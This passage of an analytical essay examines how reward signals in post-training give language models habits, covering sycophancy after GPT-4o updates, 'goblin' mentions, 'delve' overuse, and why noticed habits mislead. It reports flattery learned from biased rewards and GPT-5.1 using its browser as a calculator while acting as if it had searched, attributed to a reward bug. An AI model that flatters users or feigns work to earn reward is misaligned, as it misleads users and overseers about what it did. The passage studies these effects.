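OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024, and it says that each involves new post-training, which it describes as starting from a pretrained model. If so, one update's reinforcement learning would not simply add to the last one's. Flattery could still have built up across updates through the data, because OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning uses example answers "written by humans or existing models". The company doesn't say whether this happened. The changed mix of rewards is the better explanation for the sudden shift in April, while a longer-standing bias toward flattery in the rewards or the data is more likely to explain the flattery in March.

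### How these cases came to light

Developers investigate habits that people notice, such as a model's mentions of goblins, which are funny and easy to search for. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the same training could have produced habits that no word search would reveal, such as a preference for certain kinds of argument or a reluctance to contradict.

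People who notice a habit only after it has grown can also mistake chance for a trend, as in the earlier example of 40 tracked dispositions. Among 1,000 verbal habits with a typical random movement of 1 in the disposition score, about one will rise by 3 or more, enough to make a rare word 20 times as common. The rise of "goblin" would therefore be weak evidence of consistent drift if the audit hadn't found a reward that favoured the word. Habits whose pushes cancelled go unnoticed and unreported, so the reported cases can't be used to estimate how often a slightly biased reward leads to a large shift.

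Usually only the developer can trace a habit to its cause. Users discovered GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes, but they could not see the rewards. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reported an outsider's tests of five GPT-5 models. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one answer out of ten, and the three later models never did. The tester concluded that the evidence counted against a side effect of training on human feedback. But ten answers per model are too few to support that conclusion, because a habit that appears in 1% of answers would show up in only about one in ten samples of that size.

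In outside research summarised by *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that model architecture or the original training data explained the overuse of "delve". Their comparisons were consistent with training on human preferences as the cause, but they left the question open. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o are better documented by independent sources. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, but the explanation based on reward signals still comes from OpenAI.

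Developers can find less visible habits if they look for them. GPT-5.1 learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI adds that an evaluation based on real ChatGPT traffic revealed the behaviour, which accounted for most of the model's deception after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, also from OpenAI, describes a method for estimating the rates of such misbehaviour before launch. The method did better than the alternatives on categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

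Choosing which habits to track before training would reduce the selection effect here too. A developer might pick 1,000 words and phrases at random, measure how each reward signal scores answers with and without them, and record how their frequencies change during the run. If consistency matters, the frequency of phrases that most datasets favour should increase more than that of phrases whose rewards are equally strong but conflict across datasets.
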